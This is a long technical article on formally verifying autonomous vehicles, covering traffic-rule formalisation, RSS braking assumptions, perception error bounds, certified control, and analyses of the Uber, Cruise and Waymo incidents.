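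A phrase can change its meaning in translation even when lawyers take part. German law requires a driver who has overtaken to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, a team that included legal scholars, expressed this as

□(merging ↔ safe_to_return),

which means that the car starts to move back exactly when there is room. They tested the formula on an overtaking manoeuvre from an existing motion planner, and the manoeuvre failed. It is hard to see how any ordinary manoeuvre could pass. The paper's definitions make "merging" true only at the moment when the car starts to return, but there is usually still room a second later.

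The manoeuvre satisfied a weaker version of the rule, □(merging → safe_to_return). This version forbids returning too early but doesn't require the car to return at all, so a car that stays in the left lane forever satisfies it. Rizaldi and colleagues mention a logic with time limits that could instead relax the original rule by requiring the car to return within a certain number of seconds, which somebody would have to choose.

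They also used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that their safe-distance checker accepts a gap exactly when the two cars cannot collide under the stated assumptions. This proof rules out a class of programming errors in the checker, but it does not help with interpreting "as soon as possible", because no theorem can show that a formula matches the intention behind a law.

### Why a parked car passes

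Safety specifications consist largely of prohibitions, and a machine that does nothing violates very few of them. A parked car, for example, never speeds, follows too closely or turns into the path of a cyclist. Similarly, a rolling controller that always requests a reduction of zero satisfies all three safety properties that Z3 proved. A language model that rewrites a program until it passes verification could therefore produce one that hardly moves the machine.

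Adding the progress property ◇(arrived), which requires the car to arrive eventually, brings other difficulties. No test drive can show a violation, because a car that has not arrived yet may still arrive later. A deadline makes the requirement testable, but no program can meet it if the road stays blocked. A proof of progress must therefore assume that other people will let the car through, whereas a safety proof can assume that they behave as badly as the model allows. These difficulties may be one reason specifications so often leave progress out.

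Traffic law offers a partial solution, because it prohibits some kinds of inaction. One of the motorway rules that Maierhofer and colleagues formalised forbids a car to stand still unless it is in congestion or behind a stationary vehicle. Another forbids it to drive at least 15 m/s slower than it properly could, unless a slow vehicle is in front. Software can check both rules at every moment, as it can the extra line for the steel mill.

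The rule against standing still also has a gap. As written, it applies even on the hard shoulder and makes no exception for emergencies, so a car that develops a fault and pulls over safely would violate it, although goal-aware RSS was used to prove this same manoeuvre safe. A missing exception can thus make a specification reject good behaviour. Engineers notice this kind of mistake more easily because a sensible program fails.

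### When the brakes are weaker than the proof assumes

The RSS gap of 39.1 metres at 30 m/s depends on the car being able to brake at 6 m/s². Suppose worn tyres or wet brakes reduce this to 4 m/s². The braking distance after the response time rises from 80.1 to 120.1 metres, and the required gap becomes

15.00 + 0.25 + 120.13 − 56.25 = 79.13 metres.

The theorem is still true, but a car that keeps a distance of 39.1 metres no longer meets its conditions. In the formula's worst case, the car would hit the vehicle ahead at about 18 m/s (64 km/h), just after that vehicle had stopped.

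Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how often such assumptions might fail. Intel, which was using RSS in its test cars with Mobileye, funded the work and employed Weast. The paper lists many causes of weak braking, including overheated brakes, cold tyres and worn treads. Braking is also weaker downhill, where gravity works against the brakes, and in bends, where the tyres need part of their grip for turning. Knowing the average road conditions helps little, because the vehicle ahead may brake in a cleared tyre track while the car behind, slightly to one side, slides on ice.

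The vehicle ahead may also stop faster than the formula allows, for instance because its owner has fitted better tyres. In the most extreme example, it slides through an icy valley, up the far side and back down into the car that was following it. The analysis also exposed the mid-braking collision described earlier. The corrected formula rules out that collision by also calculating the gap needed when both vehicles are travelling at the same speed, and using the larger of the two gaps.

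*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) warns that a car that assumes the worst values everywhere would keep extremely long gaps, hold up traffic and annoy other drivers. By a rough calculation, a lane of 5-metre cars keeping exactly the required gap at 30 m/s carries about 2,450 cars an hour with gaps of 39.1 metres, but only about 1,280 with gaps of 79.1 metres. The same paper recommends adjusting the parameters to what society expects where the cars drive, and describes them as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". On this view, part of the specification is a policy decision, and a proof cannot show that the decision was right.

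Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a vehicle may operate into many small regions, such as dry and level road or ice on a hill, each with its own parameter limits and its own proof. In their example, a car follows another vehicle, both travelling at 25 m/s. If the car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is 9.8 m/s²) and the vehicle ahead at no more than 1 g, a gap of 40.5 metres is enough. If the car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, while the vehicle ahead has excellent grip, the gap must be 727 metres. With a single set of parameters, the car would have to keep the longer gap on a dry summer day as well.

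This division keeps probability out of the proofs. Within a region the guarantee is absolute, and the uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region. Koopman and colleagues want the selection to draw on weather data, maps and past experience, so that a car slows down before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it has detected no ice. The car needs to switch regions early, because a car that is following at 39.1 metres when it discovers it can brake at only 4 m/s² is already 40 metres too close. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

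Other drivers' behaviour raises a similar problem. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a language model ranks possible driving actions. The system combines each action with formalised traffic rules and uses reachability analysis to reject actions that leave the car no safe and lawful way to continue. The analysis needs a prediction of where other road users will be, and Lin and colleagues state that the strength of the guarantee depends on the prediction's accuracy.

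The check also relies on an approximation, because the exact set of safe and lawful states is generally too hard to compute. The system instead uses a slightly larger set that encloses it. A larger set is fine for proving that a car cannot reach a dangerous state, but this check passes an action if the set is not empty. The larger set may contain states even when the exact set is empty, so passing the check shows only that a safe manoeuvre may exist. A motion planner can still search the larger set for an actual trajectory, and the system keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre in reserve.

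## How can verified logic fail when perception is wrong?

A car can keep exactly the distance that its proof requires from the position its sensors report, and still be too close to the car that is really there. Write s for the true state of the car and its surroundings, ŝ for the perception system's estimate of that state, and π for the control program. A safety proof that allows for sensor error then has this form:

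for all s and ŝ: if |ŝ − s| ≤ ε, then the action π(ŝ) is safe in s.

The ground-robot proofs by Mitsch and colleagues are of this kind, with an ε of 10 centimetres for position in the earlier example. The proof covers the whole if-then statement, but nothing in the code ensures that the "if" part is true, and it has to be true every time the program runs. The program receives only ŝ, so it cannot compare ŝ with s. If perception reports an empty road, the program returns the same action whether the road is empty or somebody is lying on it.

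### Why there is no formula for a pedestrian

Engineers could try to verify the perception system as well. They would need a specification such as "whenever the camera image shows a pedestrian, the output contains a pedestrian". The second half is easy to formalise, because the output is a list of labelled objects. The first half is hard because an image from a two-megapixel colour camera consists of about six million numbers between 0 and 255, and the specification would have to state which combinations of them show a pedestrian.

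Defining a pedestrian as an upright shape with two legs leaves out wheelchair users, people lying in the road and children whose heads are just visible above a parked car. A looser definition includes statues and shop-window dummies. An image is only evidence that a pedestrian is there, and no condition on its pixels could be exactly right, because a life-size photograph on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels as a person.

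In practice, people label example images, and engineers train and test the network on those labels. A computer can check the network's answer on every labelled image, but even a million labels don't specify the right answer for the next image the camera takes. Proofs about perception networks do exist, for instance that slightly brightening an image does not change the output. Like the robustness proofs for the Atari decision tree, they show that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

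Distances and speeds are easier to specify, since "the reported gap is within 1 metre of the true gap" is a precise statement. But proving it requires a model of how true gaps produce images, and the methods for bounding perception error in the next section differ mainly in how they work around the need for such a model.

### What a safety margin can absorb

In the earlier example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the safe distance under the RSS formula is 39.1 metres. Suppose the leader is really travelling at 28 m/s and perception reports 30. Braking at 8 m/s², a car at 28 m/s stops in 49 metres, which is 7.25 metres less than the program expects. The follower therefore needs

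15.00 + 0.25 + 80.08 − 49.00 = 46.33 metres

but keeps only 39.1. In the formula's worst case, it hits the leader at about 9 m/s (34 km/h).

If the engineers know that the reported speed is never more than 2 m/s too high, they can have the program subtract 2 m/s from every reading, and the proof applies again. The car then keeps 46.3 metres from any leader reported at 30 m/s, even when that reading is correct. The table gives the gap for other errors, with all other values unchanged.

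| Kind of error | Example | Gap the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded measurement error | perception reports the gap as 3 m longer than it is | 42.1 m |
| Bounded measurement error | perception reports the leader's speed as 2 m/s too high | 46.3 m |
| Wrong class | perception takes a motorcycle that can brake at 10 m/s² for a car | 50.3 m |
| Late detection | perception reports the leader's braking half a second late | 60.1 m |
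| Lost track | the program remembers the leader but gets no new reading for one second | 81.8 m |
| Missed object | the leader never appears in the estimate | no finite gap is enough |
| Invented object | perception reports a car that does not exist | 39.1 m, but the car brakes for nothing |

Delays increase the required distance because they lengthen the response time in the formula. To allow for misclassified objects, engineers can assume that every object belongs to the most dangerous class, but this soon becomes impractical. The small robot from the earlier section has to keep 0.41 metres from an object that never moves. If any object might be a cyclist travelling at 6 m/s, the robot has to keep 4.3 metres from every chair and could not get through a doorway.

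The missed car is different because its gap never enters the calculation. If perception leaves the only car ahead off the list of gaps, the nearest-object loop from the section on code proofs returns its starting value of 200 metres, and the self-driving car accelerates. The loop's invariant still holds because it concerns only the list. Adding 100 metres to the required distance raises it to 139.1 metres, which is still less than 200, so the car still accelerates. Adding 161 metres would make it brake, but it would also brake on every empty road.

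A car that brakes for an invented object risks being hit from behind, not hitting something ahead, because many drivers follow too closely, as the German motorway recordings showed. Engineers therefore often make the car filter out doubtful detections or wait for confirmation before braking. This reduces invented objects but makes late and missed detections more common.

### One miss in a thousand frames

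Suppose tests show that a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of a thousand. At ten frames per second, the detector would have to miss five frames in a row to lose the pedestrian for half a second. If the misses were independent, the probability of this would be 0.001⁵, or one in a million billion, which is small enough to ignore.

But misses are not independent. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same coat, in the same light and against the same background, so whatever caused one miss will probably cause the next. If a miss is followed by another 90% of the time, the probability of missing five given frames in a row is 0.001 × 0.9⁴, or about one in 1,500. That is more than 600 billion times the probability for independent misses at the same miss rate per frame.

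In the extreme case, a detector sees 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians in every frame and never sees the other one. If all of them stay in view equally long, its miss rate per frame is also one in a thousand, but a faster camera would not help it detect the missed pedestrian. A fleet that passes 100,000 pedestrians a day would fail to see 100 of them. The relevant figure is the miss rate per encounter, and measuring it requires a very large number of separate encounters, which is the mileage problem described in the first section.

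Multiplying the miss rates of two sensors can understate how often both miss the same object. A camera and a laser rangefinder (lidar) that each miss one object in a thousand will both miss one in a million only if their failures are unrelated. Heavy rain, for example, can degrade both sensors at once.

### Tempe, March 2018

In two well-documented crashes, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, we can separate perception errors from decision rules that worked as designed. As far as is publicly known, neither company had formally verified its software, so neither crash contradicts a proof.

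On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s).

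| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the woman | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | travelling along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | travelling along the left lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | travelling along the left lane |
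| 1.5 | other | stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, with no room to steer around it; the software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | suppression ends; an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |

The perception error was in how the system classified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian during those 5.6 seconds, and a per-frame miss rate hides this kind of persistent failure. Lidar did detect her position for more than five seconds, and anyone who saw those positions in order would have noticed that she was moving towards the car's lane.

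The software could not use them because, whenever an object's class changed, it ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. A newly classified "other" object had no history and no assumed destination, so the software treated it as stationary. If the history had been kept, the software could have measured her sideways movement under any label. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's normal braking limits.

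Two further rules governed the last 1.2 seconds. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried about false alarms, in which the software detected objects that weren't there. The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began, and it covered nearly 19 metres in that second. Police estimated that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Since brakes take time to build up force, it is doubtful that braking immediately would have stopped the car in time, but the impact would have been much slower.

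The software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed after that second only if this would prevent the collision. Braking that hard could no longer prevent it, so the car slowed gradually and hit her at 39 mph.

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and each of these rules worked as its designers intended. A proof that the code matched its design would have confirmed only that the one-second delay was implemented as specified. Checking the code against the RSS formula would have exposed the delay as a problem, because adding a second to the response time raises the required gap in the motorway example from 39.1 to 81.8 metres.

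The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and risk assessment among the contributing factors. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when the system reclassifies it, and to brake at its maximum even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

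### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her in front of a driverless car in the next lane, operated by Cruise, then a robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) released a law firm's report to Californian regulators. The report deals mainly with what the company told officials after the crash, but its appendix is a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the report and its appendix into a single timeline, given here in seconds from the Cruise car's impact with the pedestrian.

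| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | the car predicts that the pedestrian will cross its lane, and continues to accelerate |
| −4.8 | the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | the Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the car's camera |
| −2.0 | the car loses its steady track of her and from then on detects her only intermittently |
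| −0.78 | she enters the car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead; immediate braking would have avoided contact |
| −0.25 | the car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | the car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | the car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | the car starts to pull over |
| 8.8 | the car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

Several perception errors led to the dragging. The car lost track of the pedestrian. Its bodywork hid much of her from the lidar near the bumper, which contributed to the car misjudging the direction of the impact. Her feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car also got its own location wrong and did not recognise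 that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

The decision to move was consistent with these inputs. In Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company explains that the response to a collision depended on the other road users involved, the place of impact and the apparent severity. In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. Suppose, to simplify, that the rule was to stay after a frontal impact and pull over after a side impact. Two specifications then look almost the same:

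□(reported_impact = front → stay)
□(true_impact = front → stay)

The car's behaviour satisfied the upper formula and violated the lower one. A proof about the code can establish only the upper formula, because the program does not receive the actual location of the impact as an input.

The rule was also poorly suited to a car that could misread a collision, because it let the car move off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff had seen anything. Koopman argues that the car's recent data suggested it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her, and that it should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving. A rule that keeps the car still after any unexplained contact would depend much less on accurate perception than one based on the direction of impact. But it would also leave more cars blocking traffic, and Cruise was already in conflict with the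 city over congestion.

Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this situation. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is too rare for a few months of test driving to reveal.

The earlier part of the timeline is harder to attribute to perception. Fox Business reports that Exponent concluded the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman disagrees, because the car was tracking a pedestrian stranded in the next lane with a vehicle heading towards her. He adds that the car gained 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds in which she was crossing the car's lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone in time. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action needed to protect the person, so accelerating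 may have been illegal. Perception was correct at that point. A specification that forbids accelerating towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk refers only to things the car had already detected, so a verifier could have found the violation without modelling the camera.

### When the car sees the hazard and responds wrongly

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. On faster roads, its software could slow for such water without stopping. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as an interim measure, restricted where and when they drive if flooding is likely. Better sensors would not have changed the outcome, because the car had already detected the hazard. If the response came from a readable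 rule, a reviewer or a solver could have found the fault, provided that a written requirement said the car must stop.

A recall from the previous year involved two rules in conflict. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software also had a feature to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo has not published the code, but a readable version of the conflict might look like this:

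```
action = DRIVE
if school_bus_lights_flashing:
    action = STAY
if blocking_priority_vehicle:
    action = DRIVE          # overrides the line above
```

A solver that looks for a case with flashing lights and the action DRIVE finds one immediately, because the lights can be flashing while blocking_priority_vehicle is true. Tests could easily miss this case. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing trouble, until an August 2025 release changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. A proof about the rules would have covered every value of blocking_priority_vehicle, regardless of how often the old prediction method set it to true.

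Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to this behaviour. Its update prioritised staying still, but The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the American road safety regulator is examining whether the fix worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the update's installation.

The public record does not always show whether a failure came from perception or from the decision logic. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers robotaxis that drove into motorway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix, the cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp, which is a perception error. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction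 zone".

An engineer with a readable control program and a recording of its inputs could settle such a question by rerunning the program on the recorded estimate. If the estimate contained the closed lane and the program still directed the car into it, the rule was at fault. If the lane was missing from the estimate, the engineer has to examine the perception system, although a more cautious rule might still have kept the car out.

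## How far can perception be brought inside the proof?

A safety proof that allows for sensor error holds only while the reported state stays within ε of the true one. Researchers have tried to replace this bare assumption with evidence about the network that produces the estimate. For the reported gap to the car ahead, that evidence could take any of these forms:

- For every image in a stated set, the error is at most 1 metre.
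- For an image drawn at random from a stated distribution, the error is at most 1 metre with 99% probability.
- In a test on 10,000 images, the error was at most 1 metre on 9,900 of them.

Only a perception guarantee that holds for every image can be used directly in an ordinary safety proof. A probabilistic guarantee can at best give a probability of safety, and only if the images on the road come from the distribution the guarantee is based on. A rate measured on test images describes only those images, and applying it to the road requires a separate argument.

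### How much error can the controller take?

A perception contract is a bound on perception error that is enough for the controller's proof. Engineers can find one by working backwards from the controller, so they never have to define a lane in terms of pixels. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, did this for a simulated electric car that keeps its lane. A network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a camera image, and other software converts them into the car's distance d from the lane centre and its angle psi to the lane. A short readable program then steers:

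```
delta = psi + atan2(K*d, v)       # v is the speed, K a constant
if delta >= delta_max:
    delta = delta_max
elif delta <= -delta_max:
    delta = -delta_max
return delta
```

The invariant is that the size of psi + atan2(K\*d, v), calculated from the car's true position, never grows from one step to the next. The team divided the positions within 1.2 metres of the centre and 15 degrees of the lane's direction into up to 160 cells, and treated each cell as follows:

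1. They ran LaneNet on at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula to its typical output, including any constant bias.
2. An optimiser searched for the smallest deviation from that typical output that would break the invariant. The contract permits only smaller deviations.
3. The model checker CBMC verified the code of the controller and the motion model for every output that the contract permits.
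4. They measured how often LaneNet's output on test images met the contract.

The proof in step 3 covers every permitted output, but step 4 yields only a measured rate. With the finest division, the rate exceeded 90% in several cells. It was very low in a band of cells where the tracking error is already close to zero because the car is either centred or heading back at just the right angle. Almost any misreading there makes the error grow, so the contract allows very little inaccuracy. Hsieh and colleagues consider this less of a problem near the centre, since the car is where it should be, and suggest a better invariant for the rest of the band.

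They also warn against reading the rate as a probability of safety. Their test positions were spread evenly over each cell, whereas a car that keeps its lane well spends most of its time near the centre, where LaneNet meets the contract least often. When a frame falls outside the contract, the proof no longer covers the car's next step, though the car may still stay in its lane.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract while the machine is running to work out which true states are compatible with the network's output. The controller then chooses an action for the riskiest of those states, which makes it more cautious. The evidence that the real network meets the contract still comes from sample data.

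### From measured errors to a probability

*Conformal prediction* uses measured errors to bound the next one. Suppose engineers compare the reported gap with the true gap in 999 situations and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next situation is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the extended list. So if the 990th measured error is 1.8 metres, the probability that the next error is at most 1.8 metres is at least 99%. For n measurements and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

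This works for any network and any distribution of errors, but "of the same kind" has an exact meaning, called *exchangeability*. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a joint distribution that stays the same however we reorder the measurements. This means nobody could tell from the errors alone which one came from the road and which came from the calibration data.

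The guarantee breaks easily when conditions change. Suppose the error exceeds 1.8 metres in 0.5% of dry daytime situations and in 10% of rainy nights. If rainy nights made up 5% of the calibration situations and dry days the rest, the overall rate is just under the promised 1%. In a month when rainy nights make up 40% of the driving, it rises to 4.3%, even though the rate for each condition is the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that changing only the mix of diagnoses in the test data also broke the guarantee.

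*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) calls exchangeability "difficult to verify and often violated in practice". *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman and Deshmukh, 2026) uses conformal prediction to forecast the movements of other road users, and states that the guarantees fail once the environment differs from the training data. More robust versions enlarge the bound to allow for a shift, but this requires knowing or estimating how large the shift could be.

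The control program can also cause a shift. If engineers add 1.8 metres to the required gap, the car follows from further away, where its distance errors are probably larger than those in the calibration data.

The 99% also applies only to a single reading. At ten readings per second, adding up the failure probabilities gives 100% after ten seconds, which is no guarantee. To get 99% for the whole ten seconds this way, the engineers need 99.99% for each reading and at least 9,999 calibration examples. They could instead treat each drive as one example and record its largest error, but then they need at least 99 separate drives.

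Bounds that vary with the machine's state can be tighter, because perception is often more accurate in some states than in others. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) used such bounds in a reachability analysis and obtained much smaller reachable sets than with bounds that depend only on time. Its case study is mountain car, a toy problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill.

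### A network replaced by a table of its mistakes

A single error bound treats all errors of the same size alike, although some do far more harm than others once the controller has acted on them. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, therefore put the frequency of each mistake into the model. They studied TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that guides aircraft along taxiways. It estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is heading. The team sorted these outputs into five positions and three headings, ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted its answers. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix. For the heading it looks like this:

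| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The model replaces the camera and the network with tables of probabilities. At each step it draws a reported heading from the table row for the true heading, and a reported position from a similar table. A small rule-based controller then turns left, turns right or goes straight, and a simple motion model moves the aircraft. The probabilistic model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all runs in which the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees.

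One such run can be followed by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The network reports the right position (84.2%) but a heading to the left (30.4%), so the controller turns right. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right, but the network reports that it is on the line (33.9%) and heading left (10.7%). The controller turns right again, and the aircraft exceeds 35 degrees. The probability of this run is

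0.842 × 0.304 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.009.

When the rarer routes to the same failure are included, the printed model gives a failure probability of about 1% over the first two steps. One turn in this coarse model changes the heading by a whole class, so the figure is not an estimate for a real aircraft.

PRISM finished the calculation for a horizon of 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, because the size of the model doesn't depend on the size of the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that uses values inside the network to reject doubtful images. It rejected 18% of the images, raised heading accuracy on the rest from 70% to 76%, and lowered the calculated probability of failure.

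These results assume that the images are independent samples from a fixed distribution. The model also treats mistakes at each step as independent, but mistakes in consecutive frames often share a cause, such as a skid mark. The run above needs two wrong reports of "left" in a row, so a shared cause would make it more likely than it is in the model.

The network never mistook a left heading for a right one in 2,101 images, so the table lists a zero and the model treats this mistake as impossible. At 95% confidence, however, the data are compatible with a rate of up to 0.14%. The team calculated confidence intervals for the probability of failure but left out transitions that never occurred in the data. The calculation also did not finish within two hours for horizons longer than four steps.

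### Proofs about sets of images

To prove something for every image in a set, engineers must first describe the set. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to do this for real-world images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a second neural network as the description.

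They trained this generator on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. Its inputs are the aircraft's distance p from the centre line, its heading error θ, and two numbers for other variation, such as where the dashes of the centre line fall. Its output is an image of 8 × 16 grey pixels. The team connected the generator to a perception network that estimates p and θ from these images, and a readable rule sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The combined network has four inputs instead of the 128 pixels of an image, which is few enough for existing verification tools.

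The team then divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of possible steering angles in each, and used reachability analysis to follow the aircraft from cell to cell. If the aircraft starts on the runway within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. For some starting points near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, the team could not rule out that it would leave the runway.

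The guarantee holds for every image the generator can produce, so its value depends on how well those images match real ones. One version of the generator seemed to produce only views between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on it would have been valid, but would not have covered a runway with a dash in view. Katz and colleagues noticed this when they looked at the generated images, and used a better version. They also calculated how far each training image was from the nearest image each version could produce, and the faulty version did worse. Neither check can reveal conditions missing from the training images, such as other weather or times of day.

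Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, describe the images with a formula instead. In the driving simulator Carla, they rendered the view from the same spot twice, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. Their set contains every blend of the two pictures:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The proof therefore covers every pixel-by-pixel mixture of a clear picture with one particular picture of fog, night or low sun, at fixed places along a lap (133 places on one of the two roads). It doesn't cover rain, snow, glare, combinations of conditions, views from other places, or objects that are in neither picture.

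Blending a clear picture with a foggy one also does not reproduce milder fog. In real fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance. If the full fog leaves 4% of a distant lane marking's contrast, fog half as dense leaves 20%, but an equal blend of the two pictures leaves 52%.

The networks in this study steer directly from the image, without a readable program, but the same method could bound the position that a perception network passes to such a program. A refined form of interval analysis carries the range of s through the network's layers to compute bounds that contain every possible steering command. Ghalan and colleagues compare each command with the one the same network gives in clear conditions and average the differences over the lap. The network passes if this average stays below 0.84 degrees for every combination of strengths along the lap. A constant error of 0.84 degrees would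 use up the car's 0.67-metre margin in 1.85 seconds. They chose that time to fit the highway laps on which cars began to leave their lane.

On the simulated highway, the verdicts agreed with test drives in all six cases involving fog, night or low sun. On an urban road, they agreed in four of six. In the other two, the network drove safely in the test drives but failed the check, which allows the strength of the fog or darkness to vary from place to place in a way that it did not in any test drive.

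On the urban road, a network trained only in clear conditions averaged 0.69 of the limit in full fog and 1.01 at 41% strength. It left its lane on every attempted lap in full fog, even though its average there was within the limit. The same happened in low sun, where the average was 0.37 of the limit. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures in fog to the intermediate strengths, but those laps were all in full fog. An average within the limit evidently doesn't ensure that the car stays in its lane, perhaps because errors to the left in one place cancel errors to the right in another. The calculation holds for every blend in the set, but it establishes a weaker property than lane keeping. The team leaves test drives at intermediate strengths to future work.

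### Evidence that the lane is clear

Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, leave the perception network out of the proof. Finding a clear path among lidar reflections in a snowstorm takes complicated software, but checking a well-chosen selection of those reflections does not. In their design, the main controller has to submit a certificate with each action. The certificate contains lidar points that the sensor has signed digitally, so the controller can select points but cannot invent or alter them. A small checker tests three conditions:

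- Distance: every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from top to bottom.
- Density: neighbouring points are no further apart than a fixed limit.

Each reflection is evidence that nothing blocked the beam before it reached the point where it reflected. If the beams cross the whole lane at most 20 centimetres apart, horizontally and vertically, no upright object more than 20 centimetres wide and tall can be within the stopping distance.

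In the nearest-object loop, a missed object made the car accelerate. Here, leaving out the points on an object makes a hole in the certificate, so the checker rejects the action. The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates despite the confetti when the way was clear. It rejected the certificate from a controller altered to filter out the cables as if they were snow.

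The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepares the certificate. Jackson and colleagues proved the checker's code correct by hand and used the SMT solver Z3 to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

The proof now depends on the sensor and on what its beams can detect. A thin pole or a sloping branch can fit between the points, and a beam that passes through a glass door returns a point from the room behind it. The checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, so the car may stop for either. The three conditions also don't account for motion, so a pedestrian about to step into the lane doesn't affect them.

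Speed is another limit. The lidar on the test car scans in 16 rows about 2 degrees apart. At 75 metres, the distance a car needs to stop from 30 m/s, the rows are 2.6 metres apart, so a whole car can fit between two of them.

Cameras make it harder to find suitable evidence. MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars* describes a lane-marking certificate that contains a signed image and the proposed lane lines. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel, are the right distance apart and match the markings in the image. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) calls it uncertain whether the approach suits sign classification or object detection. A lane has a known shape that a few lines of code can check, but it is hard to think of an equally simple test for whether an image shows a pedestrian.

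### Small images and low speeds

The studies differ in what they cover as well as in the kind of result they offer:

| Study | Sensor data | Driving conditions | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | 512 × 256 colour images | simulated car at one fixed speed; straight roads, day and dawn | proof if the contract holds, and a measured rate at which it holds |
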